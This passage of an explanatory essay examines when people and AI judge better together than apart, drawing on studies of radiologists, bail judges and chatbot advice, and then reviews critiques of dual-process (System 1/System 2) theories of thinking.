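| Hospital B, radiologist | 40 | 40 | 80 |
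| Hospital B, program | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Hospital A can give the children's scans to the radiologist and the adults' scans to the program, and get 45 + 45 = 90 right. If Hospital B divides the work the same way, it still gets 80 right, because the patient's age doesn't predict which reader will be right there.

Hospital B may gain if both the radiologist and the program read every scan, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 scans, both are right on 65, only the radiologist on 15, only the program on 15, and neither on 5. Because a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, they disagree on the 30 scans that only one of them gets right, and someone has to settle those. Tossing a coin would settle about 15 correctly, for a total of 80, the same as either reader alone. A radiologist who picks the right answer in 20 of the 30 would bring the total to 85. But if both readers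 get the same 20 scans wrong, they never disagree, and comparing their answers can't help.

For a person and a machine to judge better together than either does alone, they must therefore make mistakes on different cases, and someone must know well enough which of them to trust on each one.

The second condition is harder to meet when one reader is better than the other. Suppose the program reads 80 scans correctly and the radiologist 70, and the program is right in 20 of their 30 disagreements. To improve on the program, the radiologist has to settle more than 20 of the 30 correctly. Settling them by coin toss would bring the total to 75 on average, below the program's 80.

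Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that when the person and the machine agree, the final decision follows them. The pair then beats both of its members if, and only if:

- the person is right more often than not when the final decision sides with the person against the machine
- the machine is right more often than not when the final decision sides with the machine against the person

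The pair's answer differs from the machine's only when the pair adopts the person's answer, and each such case is either a gain or a loss compared with using the machine alone. The second line follows by swapping the person and the machine. Grove and Meehl in effect apply the first line to clinicians in their argument about experts' overrides.

People who judge badly may also be bad at knowing when to trust a model. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a study of people who made forecasts with a model's help, reports that the ability to tell when the model will be useful is closely linked to the ability to forecast well.

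### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

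Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is a strict standard, because the researchers knew the results when they identified which was better. A manager choosing between a person and a program may not know, and when the two are close, the one that scored higher may just have been lucky. Vaccaro and colleagues found that where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. This was the largest difference they found, and luck is unlikely to explain it. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

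In one team's experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but worse than the AI alone on another. Participants saw the AI's prediction and sometimes a description of how accurate it was on that type of item. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If the people and the AI made their mistakes on the reviews independently, they would have disagreed on about 48% of them, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. The joint score would then mean that people chose the right side in about 60% of the disagreements, which is better than chance but worse than always following the AI.

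The kind of task mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, the person and the AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, though this estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and the true gain could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has a part that needs insight and a routine part that an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

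Under the division-of-labour argument, people and machines should do separate parts of a job, but researchers had hardly tested this. Only three of the experiments divided the sub-tasks in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but it came from four comparisons, too few to rule out a loss.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the team checked samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The remaining comparisons, more than nine-tenths of the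 total, didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell from them whether the person contributed anything.

In the new data, experiments in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks tended to show more complementarity. This is the best support so far for dividing the work, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division may not have caused the gain. Any division of sub-tasks counted, including ones that had nothing to do with intuition and calculation. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them tested weaker models than those now in use. If the machine's lead grows, the person will have to settle disagreements with it more accurately to add anything.

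Campagner and colleagues used seven studies of scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos to examine how clinicians settle disagreements with AI. The clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Their final decisions were more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI's in only three of the studies. In the best of these, on X-rays of the spine, the orthopaedists were right 79% of the time alone and 88% after seeing the AI's answer, while the AI was right 78% of the time.

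In the four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that these clinicians overrode the AI too often, although too much trust in machines is a problem in other settings. Clinicians and AI disagreed 3,204 times across the four studies. The clinicians kept their own answer 2,358 times and were right in 43% of those cases. They switched to the AI's answer the other 846 times and were right in 80%. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 63% of the disagreements instead of 53%.

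### Judges, managers and radiologists

Laboratory tasks may leave out the private information that could make a person's override worthwhile, but bail decisions come from real cases. An American judge who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail has to forecast what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated letting it decide. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The estimate is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used the differences between strict and lenient judges.

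That study compared an algorithm with judges working alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* whether judges who see an algorithm's advice can improve on it. In the mid-Atlantic city they studied, judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and could ignore both. According to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

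A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which needn't be a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest would have missed a court date or been arrested again. The judge had detained some of these people, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing figures from what happened when other judges released similar people.

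On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the formula left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to the defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges became more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk defendants, which did not reduce misconduct.

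Angelova and colleagues also built models that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their decisions, while the better judges did better. Most judges therefore added noise when they overrode the algorithm, and a few added useful private information. A court would struggle to identify those few from their files, because they resembled the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

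Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The good judges' advantage therefore did not come from meeting defendants. Most of what the best judges noticed was on paper, so a better formula could perhaps include it. The study does not show whether judges would do better or worse if they talked with each defendant for half an hour.

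Judges can also respond differently to the same risk score depending on whether the defendant is rich or poor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, and some of the descriptions included an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending. Adding the estimate reduced the probability of a prison sentence for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

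Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had started to use a job test. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had learned something useful at interview, the workers they chose against the test's advice should have stayed at least as long as those it recommended. An interviewer may still have a good reason to hire someone who will leave early, such as unusual ability, which length of employment doesn't measure.

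Radiologists are a more promising case because they often know the patient's history and the program may not. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw such background information. According to Angelova and colleagues, the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had the background. So these radiologists had useful information the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal's team concluded that until radiologists stop making these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, as Hospital A did, and seldom to a radiologist with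 an AI's advice.

### What advice does to the person who receives it

People can also trust a machine too much. Kahneman and Klein warned about automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. The checklist paper mentions pathologists who used a program to tell two kinds of liver cancer apart. They became more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

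Trust may not be the only reason people follow a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge might follow a recommendation without believing it because they expect more blame if they release someone against advice and it goes wrong.

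Designers have tried to make users think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs they called cognitive forcing, which made some people decide before they saw the suggestion, some wait for it, and some ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions under these designs than when the suggestions just came with explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

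People who decide before seeing the machine's answer keep their judgement independent, so they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a radiologist who forms her own opinion alongside a program from a surgeon who sees the patient's anatomy through a digital overlay. The surgeon's judgement depends on the machine from the start, so it is a poor check on the overlay. However, the clinicians in Campagner's seven studies all decided first, and in four of the studies they stuck to their own answers too often. Cognitive forcing helps to meet the first condition for complementarity, that person and machine err on different cases, but it doesn't help the person judge which of them to trust.

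### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when the advice comes from a chatbot. They gave people seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory:

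| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. On those puzzles, they followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong by design. Other researchers found a similar effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), even when the advice was wrong and people had a reason to be accurate.

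Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of thinking for oneself. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, so some who agreed with the chatbot had probably made the same mistake themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

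The results also show when this partnership would achieve complementarity. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles and people treat its advice as they did in the experiment. Their average score is then

31.5% + 39.5% × *q*

People who can consult a chatbot do better than people working alone if it is right more than about 36% of the time, but worse than the chatbot alone if it is right more than about 52% of the time. Complementarity therefore occurs only between those two figures. ChatGPT-4 was right on 96% of similar puzzles in Hagendorff's tests. People with access to a chatbot that accurate would score about 69%, and most of the shortfall would come from not consulting it. In practice they would probably consult it more once they learned how good it was, so these figures are only a rough guide. The figures still show why surrender can be sensible, as Shaw and Nave accept,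 and why it harms people only to the extent that the machine is wrong.

Two further experiments tested ways to change this behaviour. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered scores with and without the chatbot, and people still followed its mistakes. Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right helped. The share of wrong advice that they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, and they also followed right advice slightly more often. They became better at knowing when to trust the chatbot, as Kahneman and Klein would expect of people who get quick, clear feedback. Few people who ask a chatbot about a career or an illness get feedback that quickly.

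AI advice can affect people's judgement even after they stop receiving it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI in endoscopy later diagnosed less well without it. Bainbridge had warned of this loss of skill.

### System 3 and System 0

Shaw and Nave think a third system is needed to explain their results. They define System 3 as reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI, and can supplement or replace a person's intuition and deliberation. It has little in common with the System 3 proposed at INSEAD, which was a human ability.

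Their scheme usefully separates two ways of handing over work. In cognitive offloading, a person gives a tool a definite task but remains in charge of the problem, as with a calculator. In surrender, the person hands over the reasoning too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced students' retention when calculators had not. But test scores don't show how the students were thinking. The chatbot experiments have a similar problem, because their data don't distinguish people who check the chatbot's answer and miss the mistake from people who never check.

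A rival proposal, *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024), describes AI as "system 0", an artificial layer beneath Systems 1 and 2 that processes information before a person thinks about it. For example, a search engine's AI summary has already selected the relevant pages by the time the reader forms an impression.

In a later paper, *Before You Think*, the same group (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) objects to System 3. They argue that surrender is ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and that a confident human adviser would probably have produced the same results. They add that the theory covers only people who choose to consult an AI, while much of AI's influence now reaches people who haven't asked for it. They also think the theory undermines itself, because people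 surrender to something outside them, not to a part of their own minds.

The first objection is plausible, but Shaw and Nave's experiments had no human adviser, so they can't settle it. Ganapini's group also cites evidence against it. In experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, people picked up biases from an AI more strongly than from other people. If that holds generally, deferring to an AI is not quite the same as deferring to a doctor. The third objection is mostly about the word "system". Shaw and Nave say plainly that System 3 is outside the brain, and their measurements would still be valid if they called it advice.

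The idea of System 0 covers a case that the experiments on advice leave out, in which a person can't weigh an option because a program has already removed it from the list. But the idea's limits are vague. Ganapini and colleagues write that its boundary varies, that not every AI counts, and that a technology can qualify to different degrees. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the idea.

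They also claim that such systems bring their makers' aims into the user's thinking, which they call "cognitive colonization". They present it as a theoretical construct that nobody has yet isolated in an experiment. Their best evidence is a study in which people did a simulated medical task with a biased AI and kept making its errors once they no longer had its help. But students might also keep making a biased teacher's errors, and most of us would call that learning. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger doubts that people who use ChatGPT differ fundamentally from those who don't, and notes that people had similar fears about earlier inventions.

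The label also covers very different kinds of influence. Ganapini and colleagues apply it to route planners as well as search summaries, because drivers tend to treat the suggested route as the way to go. A driver who ends up in a traffic jam learns that the route was bad, but someone who reads a summary may never learn what it omitted.

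## Are there really two systems, and does the argument need them?

Anyone who proposes a System 3 or a System 0 assumes that Systems 1 and 2 exist, which many psychologists doubt. Kahneman called the systems "fictitious characters" and could have given them up without withdrawing any of his experiments. The division-of-labour argument relies on them more heavily. People who make it treat speed, ease, intuition and a feeling for other people as a single package, System 1, and leave all of it to people. They treat System 2 as another package and give it to machines. If the contents of each package don't reliably occur together, an employer can't use the labels to decide which tasks to give to machines.

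### Do the features come together?

In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that two-system theories are unclear, rest on questionable methods and have too little evidence. Theorists define the systems by different features, and a theorist whose definition runs into trouble can switch to another, which makes the general theory hard to test. Keren and Schul also doubted that the features usually listed go together as closely as these theories require.

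Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, question the two-system view by counting combinations of features. Six either-or features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If there were exactly two systems with fixed features, only two of the 64 would occur.

Some activities have features of both systems. An experienced driver changes gear quickly and with almost no effort, which sounds like System 1, but does it on purpose and can stop halfway. Someone who lies awake worrying about money thinks slowly, consciously and with effort, which sounds like System 2, but didn't choose to start and can't easily stop.

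Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Mythical Number Two* that psychologists should stop sorting mental processes into two types. Their case rests on four features: whether a person is aware of a process, intends it, can control it, and can carry it out with little attention. They argue that nobody has shown these features to be correlated and that there are good reasons to think they aren't.

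Pennycook (2018) and four other dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that theorists had already rejected the idea that all the features occur together, and that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides processes in two. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in the same issue of the journal. They wrote that hardly anyone else had rejected the idea, and that the five theorists had themselves admitted that researchers and policy experts still assume it. They also quoted recent work in which the five still described Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous and undemanding all at once. And they argued that a theory whose one defining feature is correlated with nothing else can't make any predictions.

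The last point is right, but few theorists hold the view it refutes. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) expect strong correlations between the features under conditions they specify, and deny only that the features always occur together. Such correlations may be enough for a psychologist who wants to predict that people in a hurry will make more mistakes, but they aren't enough for someone who wants to sort jobs between people and machines. If quick judgements are usually effortless, and effortless judgements are sometimes emotional, a job that calls for quick judgement may still not call for feeling.

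### One defining feature

Evans and Stanovich concede a good deal to the critics. They gave up the name "System 1" because it suggests a single thing, when it covers a whole collection of processes, including emotional reactions, habits picked up without noticing, and skills that practice has made automatic. They also separate what defines each type of processing from what merely tends to go with it:

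| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining features | runs by itself once something triggers it; makes little demand on working memory | needs working memory; lets people reason about imagined situations |
| Common but not essential | fast, unconscious, associative, open to bias | slow, conscious, rule-based, usually correct on laboratory puzzles |

Working memory holds a small amount of information while we use it. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, we can keep 340 (17 × 20) in mind while we work out 68 (17 × 4). When we reason about imagined situations, we have to keep them separate from real ones. A woman deciding whether to take a job abroad pictures her life there without believing that she has moved.

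This definition answers some of the criticisms. There can be two types of thinking even if people vary smoothly in how carefully they think, because someone can apply a rule in working memory with more or less care. Fast answers also aren't always bad. Evans and Stanovich say that Type 1 processing does well in "benign" environments, which offer useful cues that people have practised using. It does badly in "hostile" ones, which lack such cues or in which someone else arranges the cues for their own advantage, as supermarkets do when they plan their floor space.

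Mugg (2016), in *The dual-process turn*, objects that the definition is too thin to explain anything. Suppose a student says that the ball costs 10 cents. The definition lets us say that she made little use of working memory, but it doesn't explain why 10 cents came to mind, why it came so quickly, or why it was wrong. Mugg argues that to explain these things, theorists have to go back to the old list of features, and so to the view they had hoped to avoid. He also agrees with an earlier critic, Steven Sloman, that they count too much as reasoning. Their definition is so broad that it might include even recognising a face.

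Mugg's objection is weaker for Type 2. Working memory holds very little, so thinking that depends on it has to go one step at a time, which explains why it is slow and why people with more capacity do better at it. Nothing similar unites Type 1. Evans and Stanovich say that its processes are all autonomous but may differ in their origins and in how the brain carries them out. This is awkward for the division-of-labour argument, which leaves Type 1 thinking to people. A nurse's sense that a baby is ill and a shopper's liking for a familiar brand may both be Type 1, but that is no reason to expect them to be equally reliable.

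### Rules on both sides

The argument's conclusion assigns rule-based reasoning to machines. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, often the same ones, so they deny that rules separate the two. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. An experienced player does this without thinking, while a beginner can follow it as an instruction.

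Evans and Stanovich accept that both kinds of thinking follow rules, since any process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. They reply that this has no bearing on whether the same mechanism produces both. Their best evidence comes from a task in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. One example runs: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the two statements would still hold in a world where cigarettes were the only addictive things. In three experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people accepted the conclusions this often:

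| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

Both logic and belief influenced the answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see only a conflict between two rules here, and Evans and Stanovich agree that the table alone can't show more than that. But researchers have also made people do the task in a hurry or while holding something else in memory. If this only made the task harder, people would guess more often. Instead, their answers followed logic less and belief more, as we would expect if the time pressure or memory load had interfered with one process but not the other.

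A critic can still say that one mechanism uses a less demanding rule when it has fewer resources. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because brain scans show different areas active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. However, Güss and Powell cite a 2015 scanning study in which the same network of brain areas was active whether participants judged emotional expressions on faces intuitively or deliberately. Neither finding settles the matter, since one mechanism could use different areas for different rules, and two mechanisms could share an area. But the study of faces is more relevant here, because it concerns a kind of judgement that the argument reserves for people.

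### Right answers that come first

Kahneman's account of the bat-and-ball puzzle implies that people who get it right do so by correcting themselves. They think of 10 cents, check it, and arrive at 5. In 2011 Valerie Thompson and her colleagues devised a way to test this kind of claim, and Bence Bago and Wim De Neys later made it stricter. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the results. The experiments work like this:

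1. Participants read a puzzle and give the first answer that comes to mind, before a short deadline.
2. While they do so, they also have to remember something unrelated, such as a pattern of dots, which leaves them little capacity for working anything out.
3. The same puzzle then appears again, with no deadline and nothing to remember, and they give a final answer.

Researchers can then sort the participants by their two answers:

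| First answer | Final answer | What slow thinking did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | wrong | left the intuition alone |
| wrong | right | corrected the intuition |
| right | right | left a correct intuition alone |
| right | wrong | spoiled a correct intuition |

If Kahneman's account were complete, nearly everyone who finished with the right answer would have started with a wrong one. Researchers test this by measuring how many of the people who finish with the right answer had it from the start. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 are wrong both times, 12 go from wrong to right, 25 are right both times and 3 go from right to wrong. Thirty-seven finish with the right answer, and 25 of them, or about 68%, had it from the start. De Neys reports that in the real experiments, on both the bat-and-ball puzzle and other classic problems, people who finished with the right answer had usually started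 with it.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments. When they put people under time pressure or a memory load on a wide range of these puzzles, accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. As Kahneman predicted in 2003, interfering with System 2 caused more errors. But people kept about five-sixths of their accuracy, far more than we would expect if they could reach these answers only by slow thinking. The Linda problem is an exception, however, since De Neys himself had found in 2006 that a memory load sharply reduced correct answers to it.

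Someone who guesses between two options will be right half the time, so accuracy under pressure is most convincing for puzzles like the bat and ball, where people have to produce the answer themselves. De Neys admits that no experiment can prove that participants didn't deliberate at all. The theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thinking count as slow, so a defender of the old view can always say that the deadline was too long. He replies that stricter deadlines and heavier loads usually made no difference, and that the older studies supporting the theory used the same methods.

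People who get such puzzles wrong also seem to notice a problem with their answer. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and you can draw from a small tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a large tray with 9 in 100. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the chance of winning is 9% instead of 10%. Researchers compare this with a version in which the large tray has 11 red marbles, which makes it the better choice. People who choose the large tray both times generally take longer and feel less confident when it is the wrong choice, even when a memory task keeps them from working out the odds. A few studies did not find this effect.

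The same pattern appears in choices about other people. Psychologists disagree about whether we are generous by instinct and become selfish when we stop to think, or the reverse. A 2019 review found that restricting deliberation increased generous choices by only 3.1% on average. In the experiments where people answered twice, most of those who ended up choosing selfishly had already done so in their quick first answer. So someone who wants to leave kind decisions to people and calculating ones to machines can't assume that kindness comes from System 1 and calculation from System 2.

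Slow thinking still helps people explain their answers. Bago and De Neys found that people who gave the correct answer at once often struggled to say why it was correct, but could usually explain it after they had time to think. For a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a patient, being able to give the reason may matter as much as being right.

### What sets slow thinking going?

De Neys thinks the older theories share a deeper fault, the assumption that some answers are available only to slow thinking. He calls this exclusivity. The assumption makes it hard to explain how people know when to start thinking slowly. The usual explanation is that they start when their first answer conflicts with the one slow thinking would give. But they can't notice the conflict until they have done the slow thinking.

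He considers several explanations of how people switch to slow thinking and rejects them all. If a quick, effortless check could catch the mistake, people wouldn't need slow thinking, and if it couldn't, it wouldn't prompt them to switch. Some theorists add a third system that compares the answers of the other two (different from Shaw and Nave's System 3), but it too would have to wait for the slow answer. If people always thought both ways, they would waste effort on easy questions. And if they switched only when told to, nobody would solve the bat-and-ball puzzle without help.

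In his own model, both answers can come to mind quickly as competing intuitions. The number of red marbles suggests the large tray and the proportion suggests the small one. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty depends on how close together they are:

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

When *U* passes a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and three people face the marble problem:

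| | "Large tray" | "Small tray" | *U* | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | picks the large tray at once |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | stops to think |
| Carol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | picks the small tray at once |

Carol gets the right answer without any slow thinking. Ann feels a slight doubt but not enough to make her check, which fits the evidence that people who make the mistake are less confident than usual. Deliberation changes the strengths of the intuitions and ends when *U* falls back below the threshold. It needn't lead Ben to the right answer. He may spend the time looking for a reason to pick the large tray, and he may become more uncertain if he can't find one.

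De Neys presents this as a first sketch and points out a flaw in the formula. Two weak intuitions, each with a strength of 0.1, give the same *U* of 1 as two strong ones of 0.9, although only the strong conflict seems worth any effort. He suggests multiplying the result by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But the repaired formula fails when someone meets a completely new kind of problem. They have no intuition about it, so both strengths are 0. De Neys says they must then start to think, which they do under the original formula because *U* is 1, but the repaired formula gives 0, so they would never start.

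De Neys thinks the quick correct answers come from practice. Children learn fractions slowly at school, and years later they may see the proportion of red marbles at once. He admits there is little direct evidence for this yet, although some training studies are promising. If he is right, the boundary between fast and slow thinking moves as a person learns. That gives some support to the worry that people who leave the slow work to machines will never develop the intuition.

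Melnikoff and Bargh would drop the two types. Questions about effort would remain, but there are other ways to answer them. In a 2018 model by Falk Lieder and his colleagues, people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in each kind of situation. They might learn to distrust a first hunch about a tax form but trust one about a friend's mood. The model doesn't use two systems, so there is no switching between them to explain.

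### Mixtures, arguments and equations

Kenneth Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik and helped to derive the lens model equation, proposed a continuum instead of two separate systems. In his cognitive continuum theory, pure intuition is at one end, pure analysis is at the other, and most thinking is a mixture, which he called quasirationality. Tasks vary in a similar way. People tend to use intuition on a photograph with dozens of details and analysis on a table with three figures. Hammond expected people to judge best when their way of thinking suits the task. In 1987 he and his colleagues had highway engineers judge the looks, safety and capacity of roads from film strips, from bar graphs and with formulas. Engineers whose thinking matched the task tended to be more accurate, and analysis was not always more accurate than intuition.

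Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, keeps two systems, tacit and deliberate, but agrees that most decisions involve both. On either view, it is usually unhelpful to ask whether a whole job is intuitive. For example, a radiologist may take in a scan at a glance, measure a shadow, and then glance again with the measurement in mind.

In their 2011 article *Why do humans reason?* and a later book, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that psychologists have misunderstood the purpose of reasoning, which is mainly social. People produce reasons to persuade others, and they examine the reasons others give them. Mercier and Sperber regard this ability as a specialised intuition about which reasons are good, not as a separate system that supervises the rest. This would explain why people readily rationalise first impressions and judge their own arguments less strictly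 than other people's.

Their favourite evidence is Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Evans and Stanovich report that only about 10% of people get it right. Small groups that discuss it do far better, because one person who sees the answer can usually convince the others.

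If Mercier and Sperber are right, people might be good at criticizing a machine's arguments, since the arguments aren't their own. But Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed a chatbot's wrong answers, even though each came with a short explanation. They weren't arguing with the chatbot, however. Most people probably examine an argument closely only when they already hold a different opinion, and someone who asks a chatbot for the answer may not have one yet.

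Economists have meanwhile turned the two systems into an equation. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that a shopper thinks slowly with probability α and then picks the option that is best by the shopper's own preferences. Otherwise the shopper picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to its weight *w*, which reflects how attractive or noticeable it is. The probability of choosing option *x* is

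(1 − α) × *w*(*x*) / (sum of all the weights) + α, if *x* is the best option

and without the final α if it isn't. Suppose three phones have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shopper would on reflection prefer the one with 0.3, and α is 0.4. The shopper buys the best phone with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58, the most eye-catching one with probability 0.30, and the other with probability 0.12.

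Masatlioglu and Vu prove that an observer who sees what people choose from every pair and every set of three options can recover α, the weights and the preferences from those choices alone. Their model also outperforms several standard ones on data about choices between earlier and later rewards. This is an advance on theories that Keren and Schul found too vague to test. An online shop could also use the model to exploit fast thinking, by working out which order of products best serves the shop's own interests.

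But the equation's success isn't evidence of two systems in the head. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same equation would equally describe someone who remembers the best option with probability α and otherwise chooses at random, or someone who follows a trusted ranking with probability α and otherwise ignores it. They also assume at first that slow thinking always finds the best option, but relax this later. Evans and Stanovich regard the idea that Type 2 processing is always right as a fallacy.

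Other recent work concerns the names. Güss and Powell call the coining of new names for one idea the jangle fallacy. They used a language model to compare definitions of fast thinking with one another, and definitions of slow thinking with one another. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, with 1 as the maximum. We can't tell how much these scores mean, because models of this kind give fairly high scores to almost any two texts, as Güss and Powell acknowledge, and the study never scored a definition of fast thinking against one of slow thinking. The critics also have the opposite worry. Melnikoff and Bargh think psychologists have given a single name to several different things, and agreement about the name would not remove that problem.

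### Four readings and what they imply

The division-of-labour argument works best if the two systems are separate parts of the mind with fixed features, but this reading has the least support, and even Evans and Stanovich reject it. If it were true, it still would not be enough for the argument, because a single task, such as interviewing a job applicant, could need both systems. A machine that took over the slow part would need the interviewer's impressions as input, and the interviewer would need its results. Dekker and Woods warned that handing over one part of a task would change the other.

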